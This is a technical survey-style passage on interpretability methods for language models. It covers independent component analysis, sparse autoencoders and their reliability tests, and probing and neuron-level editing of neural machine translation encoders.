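A component for dishes and one for beer gave a value of 1.93, so words with extreme scores on one tended to have extreme scores on the other. Dishes and a component with words such as "statesman" and "astronomer" gave 0.99. Oyama and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare each component's top words with those of its most dependent partner and of a weakly dependent one. The model rated the most dependent partner closer in meaning 69% of the time and the weakly dependent one closer 27% of the time.

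Linking the most dependent components into a tree grouped spacecraft with aircraft and ships, and Greece with goddesses. The dependence that remains between components is therefore useful for finding related topics. It also means that a word's components are not separate facts about it, since a word about food is more likely than average to be about drink.

### Why plain ICA fails on large language models

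Li and colleagues could not get ICA to converge on BERT, which they attributed to too little data. Liu and Han (2026) had similar convergence problems with decoder-only models in *ICA Lens*, even with a million vectors per layer. They studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and fitted ICA separately to the static embeddings and to the output of each layer.

They identify two main causes. One is tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest, including those with massive activations. By the formula above, a coordinate that is large at one token in 4,096 and near zero elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of about 4,090, so a few unusual tokens can skew the search towards their directions. The other cause is the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a result only when every component has almost stopped changing between steps, so a few components that keep oscillating can make the run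 fail for a whole layer.

Liu and Han made three repairs:

- **Equal lengths.** They divide each vector by its length before centring and whitening.
- **A looser stopping rule.** If the strict rule fails, they accept the layer once 95% of its components have settled, and they mark the others as unstable.
- **Fewer components.** If the layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

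The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers passed before any reduction in the number of components.

| Vectors | Strict rule | 95% rule allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Equal lengths | 8 | 10 |

Equalising the lengths improves the fit, while the 95% rule mostly changes what counts as success. The rule still seems reasonable, since one component that keeps changing is little evidence about the other 767. However, dividing by length is not a linear operation, so equivalent versions of a network may no longer give exactly the same components.

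Convergence also doesn't show that the directions are right. With only 1,000 vectors of equal length, nine layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. In 768 dimensions, 1,000 vectors are few enough for some directions to look non-Gaussian by chance.

### What do the components of language models stand for?

To see what kind of text a component responds to, Liu and Han measured how much context it needs. For tokens that scored strongly on the component, they removed the earlier text, then restored it one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest. A component for the word "after" in GPT-2's lowest layer needed only the token itself. A component in Gemma for referring back to one of two alternatives needed 8.6 tokens on average.

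Components that depend on only one token dominate the early layers, and those that depend on the most context are often most common in the middle layers, though every layer contains a mixture. Probing studies found a similar pattern for syntax, which is strongest in the middle layers but also present in others.

Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). ICA's criterion therefore somewhat favours local patterns, which are also the easiest to name from a list of examples.

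For the main audit, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, and annotators labelled the stronger side of each. The annotators were highly confident in their labels for 127 of the 150 components, moderately confident for 8 and doubtful for 7, and found no clear meaning in the other 8. The largest group, 54 components, responded to particular words. Others responded to short phrases, capital letters, citations, discussion of video games or repeated section headings.

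The annotators checked their labels on new sentences, some that should activate the component and some that should not. For example, "The puppy ran after the ball" gave the "after" component a score of −22.7, but changing "after" to "through" gave 1.5. A second expert then wrote more sentences of both kinds to test the 127 confident labels. The expert supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6.

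This is stronger evidence than a word list because a wrong label could have failed the test. However, the second expert started from the first label, which makes agreement more likely. Liu and Han also don't report the same audit for principal components or random directions, so the result doesn't show how much of the success is specific to ICA.

Low kurtosis helps identify which of the 150 audited components are noise. Ten had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and annotators found no clear meaning for six of these and gave doubtful labels to three more. As with word2vec, ICA makes up the requested number of components with directions that are barely non-Gaussian. High kurtosis does not guarantee meaning, however, since one unexplained component had a value of 75.

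Several components describe a single token. In Qwen's static embeddings, "queen" scores highly on components for royalty, women and the letter Q, while "king" scores highly on the same royalty component and on one for the letter K. The familiar equation king − man + woman ≈ queen reduces these relationships to a single difference and leaves out spelling.

Liu and Han also traced the word "bank" through GPT-2's layers in a short story where it appears four times. All four occurrences start from the same embedding. When "bank" follows "sitting on the grassy", the higher layers add components for water, places and body movement. The last "bank" also means a river bank, but its strongest components include finance and investment. This is reasonable because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the text just before this "bank" mentions accounts and vaults, while the words that reveal its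 meaning come after it.

### Comparison with principal components and sparse autoencoders

Researchers now mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features in language models. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild each vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Training one for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute. Liu and Han compared ICA with publicly available SAEs on two tests.

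The first test, sparse probing, picks the *k* features that best separate articles in a category, such as world news, from other articles, then trains a linear probe on only those features. On average across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than PCA.

A full set of independent components is a rotation of the whitened principal components, so a linear probe that could use all of them would find the same information in both. The difference with a small *k* shows that ICA concentrates the information about a category in fewer axes than PCA does. Non-Gaussianity is therefore a better guide to these categories than variance, although the test uses labels to choose the features and doesn't depend on either method's own ordering.

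The second test sets the features most associated with a category to zero and measures how much more this harms probes for that category than probes for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs matched or overtook it as the number grew. Dictionary size probably explains part of this pattern, since ten features are 1.3% of the 768 ICA components for GPT-2 but only 0.06% of an SAE dictionary with 16,000 features. It doesn't explain everything, because SAEs with smaller dictionaries still scored below ICA in sparse probing on one Gemma layer. Liu and Han caution that the removal test is sensitive to its settings. The test also measures the effect on probes rather than on the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that the model uses these components.

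Independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find partly the same directions. Liu and Han matched each independent component to the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity. Most matches were moderate, typically around 0.4, and a few were close, at about 0.7. Closely matched components and features usually responded to the same text. SAE features tended to respond at single tokens, while some independent components stayed active over a stretch of text. One component for finance stayed active from "bank" through "deposit", "check" and "cash".

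Liu and Han take the weak matches as a sign that ICA finds structure that no single SAE feature captures well. Some of these components may be noise. The audited components with the weakest matches in Gemma and Qwen (similarities of 0.09 and 0.08) had excess kurtoses of only 0.5 and 1.0, and their labels were doubtful. The component with the weakest match in GPT-2 is a better candidate for such structure, because it clearly responded to the word "water".

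### More features than dimensions

ICA returns at most as many components as the vectors have dimensions. For example, suppose a two-dimensional space holds three equally common topics, in directions 120 degrees apart, and each word belongs to one topic. ICA returns two axes at right angles, which can line up with at most one topic. Excess kurtosis can't help choose the axes either, because it is −1.5 in every direction.

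Liu and Han say the main limit of their method is that it can't find more components than the vectors have dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 768 components probably don't cover everything the model distinguishes. Some layers passed only with a reduced number of components, and edits to those layers can rebuild the original vectors only approximately. Liu and Han suggest versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions, but they haven't yet tested them on language models. They also fitted ICA only to the vectors at each layer, not to the changes that a layer makes to them.

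## What do sparse autoencoders add to component analysis?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more features than a vector has dimensions, which PCA and ICA cannot. This matters if networks use superposition, meaning that they store more features than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space, and each representation is a sum

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

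where *m* is much larger than the number of dimensions and nearly all the strengths *a* are zero for any one token. PCA and ICA would have to miss most of the directions *f* or blend several of them into one axis.

Superposition would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, because if features outnumber neurons, each neuron has to help represent many features. Feldhus and Kopf call these mixed responses a basic problem for explaining networks neuron by neuron.

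The earlier example of three topics whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space shows how this can work. The directions are f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The third column of the table gives the dot products of the vector with these directions, and the last column replaces negative products with zero.

| Active topics | Vector | Dot products | Negatives set to zero |
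|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one topic is active, the last column shows it at its exact strength. When two are active, it shows the right topics at half their strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and none can be recovered. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together, and recovering them requires a non-linear step.

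### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE learns both the directions and the non-linear step. Its encoder computes an activity for each feature in the dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those activities:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each number in *z* is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. In the example, the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d would both be f₁, f₂ and f₃. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants *b* to minimise the average of

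L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, without which the features could be meaningless. For example, a dictionary with one feature for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values reconstructs every vector perfectly but only restates the coordinates.

The columns of W_d must have length 1. Otherwise training could halve every activity and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes activities too small. If a single feature has a true strength of *a*, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Newer designs try to avoid this:

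- **TopK** has no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activities for each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK does the same over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.
- **JumpReLU** sets an activity to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature.

Matryoshka SAEs address the tendency of large dictionaries to split a broad feature into narrow ones. They nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, and each is trained to reconstruct the vector using only its own features, so the SAE learns broad and narrow features together.

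This is still component analysis, because researchers first apply a general criterion to find the axes and only then try to name them. But no formula gives the axes, so researchers find them by training from random weights. The axes outnumber the dimensions, and they reconstruct each vector only approximately. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses PCA as a baseline. PCA rebuilds vectors perfectly but needs nearly all its components for every token, about 2,300 for Gemma 2 2B, while researchers usually train SAEs to use between 20 and 200 features per token.

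Like PCA, SAEs can miss information in low-variance directions, because squared error gives the most weight to directions with the most variance. For the four words whose part of speech lay in the low-variance second coordinate, a dictionary containing only the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) accounts for 99% of the variance with one active feature per word, but contains no information about part of speech. ICA prevents this by whitening the data, which a standard SAE does not do.

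### What do the dictionaries contain?

The method became popular in 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues) applied it to small transformers. The features found early on included ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. Within a year, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Training them takes a lot of compute; Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

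Tens of thousands of features are too many to interpret by hand, so a language model usually describes each one, based on passages in which the feature is highly active. A second model, given only the description, predicts which new passages will activate the feature, and its accuracy is the description's score. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may owe more to the second model's skill at spotting patterns than to the description.

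Many of the named features are narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) lists features for adverbs of frequency such as "often", for percent signs, and for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports features for references to women, for ungrammatical text and for the phrase "living room". The "living room" feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, so it is closer to a feature for the phrase than for the kind of room.

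In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer with different random seeds, and their results give a rough idea of how much of this content is linguistic. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the descriptions of features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, but in 4% of the descriptions of features that reappeared in at most 5% of runs. For the word "substring", the figures were 11% and 39%. The more reproducible features also included syntactic roles, grammatical constructions and groups of words with related meanings, while the less reproducible ones mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

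An SAE is unlikely to represent a broad category such as "noun" with a single feature. These SAEs allowed 64 of their 16,384 features to be active per token, so the average feature is active on one token in 256, and nouns are far more common than that. SAEs probably spread nouns over many narrower features, so individual features are a poor match for the part-of-speech labels that probes predict easily.

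Even when a general feature exists, it can fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Every pig is a mammal, so a feature for mammals is redundant whenever a feature for pigs is active. An SAE can activate fewer features by learning "mammals except pigs" instead. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption and describe how a feature for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. A feature labelled "plural nouns" could have similar gaps, and a list of the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal them.

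### Do sparse features make better probes?

An SAE computes its features from the vector, so they can't contain more information about a linguistic property than the vector does. But they might make that information easier to use, especially with few labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, including grammaticality, entailment and whether a headline ran on a front page.

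For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe (an SAE probe) on those features. They then compared choosing from five ordinary methods for probing the raw vectors with choosing from those five plus SAE probes. In both cases, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data.

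The second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got a slightly lower average score. SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They also transferred worse to new kinds of text. For example, the "living room" feature identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5, but it scored 0.64 on French translations.

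An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this may have been because the SAE probes could draw on the whole text while ordinary probes used only the last token. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of tasks. This share was 19.6% when SAE probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text and ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

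The feature for ungrammatical text often differed from the labels of CoLA, a standard dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the examples where it differed, the feature matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. But finding mislabelled sentences did not require an SAE, since an ordinary probe could also pick them out.

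These results count against using SAEs to build classifiers, but they don't show that the features are meaningless. A better test of component analysis is how well one axis represents one concept. In SAEBench, probes restricted to a few raw coordinates of a Gemma 2 2B layer scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did clearly better. On the same benchmark and layer, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.72 for the best single feature of a Gemma Scope SAE and 0.85 for the best five. ICA is competitive with SAEs on this kind of test.

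SAEBench applied eight tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The designs with the lowest reconstruction error were often not the best on other tests. At the usual levels of sparsity, TopK and BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than Matryoshka SAEs, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and description scores but worsened absorption for most designs.

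Chanin's audit shows that some of these comparisons are unreliable. One of the eight tests measures whether removing a category's features mainly harms probes for that category. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, removing 50 features each time, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. When the test removed 500 features, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. A related test, which removes a misleading association such as gender from a classifier of professions, had similar problems.

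Matryoshka SAEs had two of their five wins on these two tests, and ICA beat SAEs on the first when few features were removed. Both results are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and even that test did not distinguish well between SAEs of similar design.

### Different seeds, different features

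If an SAE's dictionary listed the model's own features, retraining the SAE should give the same list in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this with two SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

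By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had accurate descriptions, including the one for country names in court citations.

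When ICA was run on word2vec embeddings, most of the components with a clear meaning reappeared in a second run, but an SAE feature can have a clear meaning and still depend on the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues' larger experiment found more overlap between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. Across the 96 runs, features mostly fell into two groups, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in around 75% of the other runs. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's numbers probably comes from Gerasimov and colleagues' use of a smaller dictionary, a different model and a looser matching rule.

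The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable features and fed the reconstruction back into the model, its predictions got much worse. They got only slightly worse when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features, a larger number chosen because unstable features are active less often.

They also suggest that some features are unstable because there may be no best set of axes to find, as with Gaussian sources in ICA. The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space. The same pattern appeared in artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which were confined to a plane. SAEs found the plane but not the 20 individual features, and recovered the other 80 almost perfectly.

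This is a plausible account, but the region in GPT-2 is much bigger than a plane. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal anyway, so the better evidence is that the main directions from one run fitted the unstable features of another run about as well as those of their own run.

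### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

The size of the dictionary also changes what counts as a feature. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If larger dictionaries only split features this way, analysts could treat a small dictionary as a summary of a large one.

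*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that larger GPT-2 dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones lack and others that duplicate features the smaller ones already have. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. When Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, adding missing features reduced the reconstruction error, while adding duplicates increased it.

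Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six features represents a blue square with two features, each with an activity of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A dictionary of nine can have a "blue square" feature that points halfway between the blue and square directions. Its activity is √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The loss is lower for the combined feature even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

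To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a more basic set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features are at most partly combinations of them.

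### Do the features come from the model or the method?

A copy of the network with random weights is one of the most useful baselines for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used this baseline for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random and trained networks got similar description scores.

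Features from a random network can be easy to describe because the network still computes related vectors for the same token in different sentences, and "active on the word *the*" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The description score measures how predictable a feature is, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

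In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed the encoder or the feature directions at their random starting values, or let the directions move only slightly from those values. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, with reconstruction figures for JumpReLU SAEs and editing figures for BatchTopK SAEs. The editing test swaps feature activities to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

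| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this holds mostly for the directions that could move. Those directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, which still left them plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of only about 0.02.

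Truly random directions did clearly worse on both tests in the table. On sparse probing, however, they matched the trained SAE at one level of sparsity, where both scored 0.70. Among 73,728 features, a few will align with almost any concept by chance, so a good probing score for a single feature is weak evidence that the SAE learned that concept during training.

The stability of SAE features across seeds distinguishes trained from random networks much better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although feature descriptions could still score well.

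### How much still depends on the analyst?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken into smaller parts. SAEs meet none of these conditions. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. An SAE does not need a list of linguistic features, but the analyst has to choose its size, sparsity and design, and each choice changes the result. Component analysis originally appealed to researchers because they would not have to decide in advance what to look for, and SAEs fall well short of that.

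Stability across training runs is the best candidate for a test that does not depend on personal judgment, and a feature that reappears in nearly every run is not just an accident of one seed. But stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of active features per token from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. The original design with a sparsity penalty had about 80% stable features but worse reconstruction.

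Stable features can also be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, all equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. BatchTopK recovered only three features but explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Yet on GPT-2, TopK and BatchTopK were equally stable. Comparing runs with different random seeds can reveal features that depend on the seed, but if one feature for "blue square" gives a lower loss than separate features for "blue" and "square", every run can learn the same wrong feature.

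## What do the two methods explain about translation models?

Probing shows that translation models encode much of the grammar of their input sentences. Changing a single feature can alter the tense of a translation or determine whether a language model starts translating. How a model arrives at a particular translation is still largely unexplained.

A translation model has to work out what the source sentence means, follow the grammar of the target language, and track which source words it is translating. The French for "The keys rusted" is "Les clés ont rouillé". English uses "rusted" for one key or several, but French needs "ont" instead of "a" because "clés" is plural.

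In the classic design, a recurrent encoder computes a vector *hⱼ* for each source word, and a decoder writes the translation one word at a time. Before it writes word *i*, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + … + wᵢₙhₙ

The attention mechanism sets the weights, which add up to 1 and act as a loose alignment between the two sentences. The decoder combines *cᵢ* with its own previous state and the last word it generated.

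The plural in "ont" could therefore come from several sources. The encoder may have mixed the number of "keys" into its vector for "rusted", the average may include some of the vector for "keys", or the decoder may rely on "clés", which it has just written. Even if a probe can read the plural from the vector for "rusted", we still don't know which of these sources the model uses.

### What encoders learn about the source sentence

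In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight tested whether a translation model's encoder learns source grammar without grammatical labels. They trained a recurrent network to translate English into French and recorded one vector of 1,000 numbers for each of 10,000 English sentences. A logistic regression trained on 9,000 of these vectors classified the other 1,000 sentences as active or passive with about 93% accuracy. With vectors from a network trained to copy English sentences, accuracy was about 83%. A network can copy a sentence without analysing how its words fit together, so the gap suggests that translation encourages some grammatical analysis.

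In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues studied single words in languages with richer inflection than English. In all five language pairs, probes predicted part of speech more accurately from the first layer of the two-layer encoders than from the second. Yet two-layer models translated better than one-layer models. The researchers suggest that lower layers mainly capture the structure of words and higher layers their meaning.

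*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to four layers and to syntax. Morphology was again easiest to read from the first layer. The type of link between two words, such as subject or object, was usually easiest to read from the fourth. Combining all four layers gave better results than using any single layer, so neither kind of information was confined to one layer.

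The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the encoders of models that translate into English. The baseline always picks the most common label for the word or pair of words. The "tagging" column shows results for a similar network trained to output morphological tags instead of a translation.

| Source language | Morphology: baseline | Morphology: translation | Morphology: tagging | Links: baseline | Links: translation |
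|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.3 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Czech | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| Russian | 74.8 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| French | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 72.4 | 94.4 |

The tagging network gives a rough idea of how much morphology this kind of encoder could make available. Training for translation closes about four fifths of the gap between the baseline and the tagging network for Russian, but only a third for French. This makes sense if translating into English requires only some of the distinctions that the source language marks. The scores for links look more impressive, but the researchers gave the probe the two linked words, so it only had to label the link.

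The 2019 study also included an untrained network. For English source sentences, accuracy on links rose with every layer of the trained encoders but fell after the first layer of the untrained one. The improvement with depth therefore comes from training.

Average accuracy can hide differences in which sentences each model handles well. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compared a parser that uses explicit grammar rules with translation encoders and with recurrent networks trained directly on syntax. The parser was less accurate overall but often did well on sentences where the networks did badly.

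### Does the target language matter?

The 2017 study trained models on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. Arabic morphology was easiest to read from the encoder that fed an English decoder and hardest from the one that fed a Hebrew decoder, though the differences were small. One might expect the opposite, because Arabic and Hebrew have similar, rich morphology.

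Translation quality alone probably doesn't explain why the English model had better representations. Its BLEU score was the highest of the three. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. But a network that copied Arabic sentences almost perfectly scored even higher and had worse representations. Doing well at a task improves the representations only if the task requires some analysis. The 2019 paper also mentions a more detailed experiment by Bisazza and Tump with contrasting results, so the effect of the target language is still uncertain.

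The decoder encoded nearly as much morphology as the encoder. In the updated version of the 2017 study, probes identified Arabic parts of speech with 89.6% accuracy from the encoder of an Arabic-English model and 86.7% from the decoder of an English-Arabic model. Zhang and Bowman had cited the original study as evidence that encoders learn more about morphology than decoders do, which was one reason they studied only encoders.

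Attention made a much bigger difference. Without it, the encoder's score fell to 74.1%, while the decoder's fell only to 85.5%. A decoder without attention can't use the vector for each source word directly, so training does less to make each vector describe its own word. But the models without attention also translated much worse, which could explain part of the drop.

### Translation compared with language modelling

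Many earlier comparisons of training tasks used models that had also been trained on different text. Zhang and Bowman avoided this by training recurrent networks on the same English news sentences for four tasks: predicting the next word, translating into German, predicting neighbouring sentences, and copying.

Besides parts of speech, they probed for supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The supertag for a transitive verb such as "receives" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning the verb needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. There were 1,327 supertags, and choosing the most common one for each word was right only 71.6% of the time, so context matters much more here than for parts of speech.

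Language models did best on both tests. The comparison used a forward and a backward language model with their vectors joined. This pair, trained on one million sentences, beat translation encoders trained on five million.

This doesn't necessarily mean that translation requires less syntax. As Zhang and Bowman point out, a language model has to predict from the vector at every word, and the probes also predict a label at every word. A translation encoder's vectors don't have to work individually, because the decoder can use several at once. The same information could be present but harder to read from a single position. Forward-only language models also scored lower than bidirectional ones, by about 2 points on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags, so the advantage may not carry over to models that read only from left to right.

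Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tracked how information changes from layer to layer instead of comparing the best layers. They trained six-layer transformers on the same text, from the same starting weights, to translate, predict the next word or predict hidden words. To estimate how much information a vector carries about its token, they sorted five million vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token.

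In the language model, information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. In the model trained to predict hidden words, information about the current token fell at first, then rose again in the top two layers, where the model has to predict it. In the translation encoder, this information fell only slightly. The encoder also kept more information about each token's position in the sentence, which is probably useful for alignment.

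These patterns help explain why the best layer for syntax depends on the training task. A language model's top layers turn a description of the text so far into a prediction, and lose some syntactic information in the process. Voita and colleagues saw this in supertags. The part of a supertag that describes what comes before a word became more prominent in the language model's lower layers, then faded as the part that describes what comes after the word grew. A translation encoder doesn't predict words from its top layer, so that layer probably discards less syntax. This fits the 2019 probing results, in which the last of the four layers was usually best for links between words.

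Their other tests checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours had the same token, position or supertag. Nearest neighbours, like the clusters, depend on distances, and a few high-variance directions can dominate those distances. A probe might therefore still recover a feature that becomes less visible in these measurements.

### Changing a translation by changing a neuron

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important features without deciding in advance what those features should be. They reasoned that if several models learn the same feature independently, it probably matters to the task. They trained 18 recurrent models on United Nations documents, with three for each of five target languages and three that copied English. The three models in each group used different parts of the data.

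A neuron here is a single coordinate of the encoder's 500-number vectors. One of their rankings scores neuron *i* by its strongest correlation with any neuron *j* in the other 17 models:

score(i) = max over j |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|

where *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the two neurons' values across the same words. Single coordinates are a more reasonable unit in these networks than in word2vec, because a recurrent network of this type applies some of its operations to each coordinate separately. Another ranking dropped this restriction. It ran PCA on each model's vectors, kept enough components for 99% of the variance, and then searched for the directions that correlated best between models.

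Setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero in an English-Spanish model lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked. Removing five directions instead lowered it by 15 points. So this model relies on the features that models share. Zeroing a neuron can remove a constant as well as information, as with massive activations, so some of the drop may have little to do with language.

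Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position or identity, and others responded to text in parentheses, dates or plural nouns. One neuron in an English-Arabic model had positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its closest counterparts in the French and Spanish models had absolute correlations of 0.69 and 0.56 with it, compared with at most 0.33 in the copying models. Tense apparently becomes a much more distinct feature when a network has to translate than when it only has to copy.

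Correlation still can't establish that the decoder uses this neuron to choose a tense. Bau and colleagues tested that by setting the neuron to a new value before decoding:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here *μ₁* is the neuron's average for the original tense, *μ₂* is its average for the new tense, and *β* is a constant they chose. A *β* of −1, for example, gives the neuron its average value for the new tense. In "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", modifying the neuron changed the French verb from "a appuyé" to "appuie". In the English-Spanish model, changing one neuron turned 820 of 1,225 past-tense verbs (67%) into the present. Another 311 ended up in neither tense. The best setting lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

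This is better evidence that the model uses the feature than a drop in translation quality would be, because the output changed in the way the researchers predicted. However, they chose which neurons to edit by how well each one predicted labelled tenses, not by the correlation ranking. The experiment therefore supports finding features with labels as much as finding them without labels.

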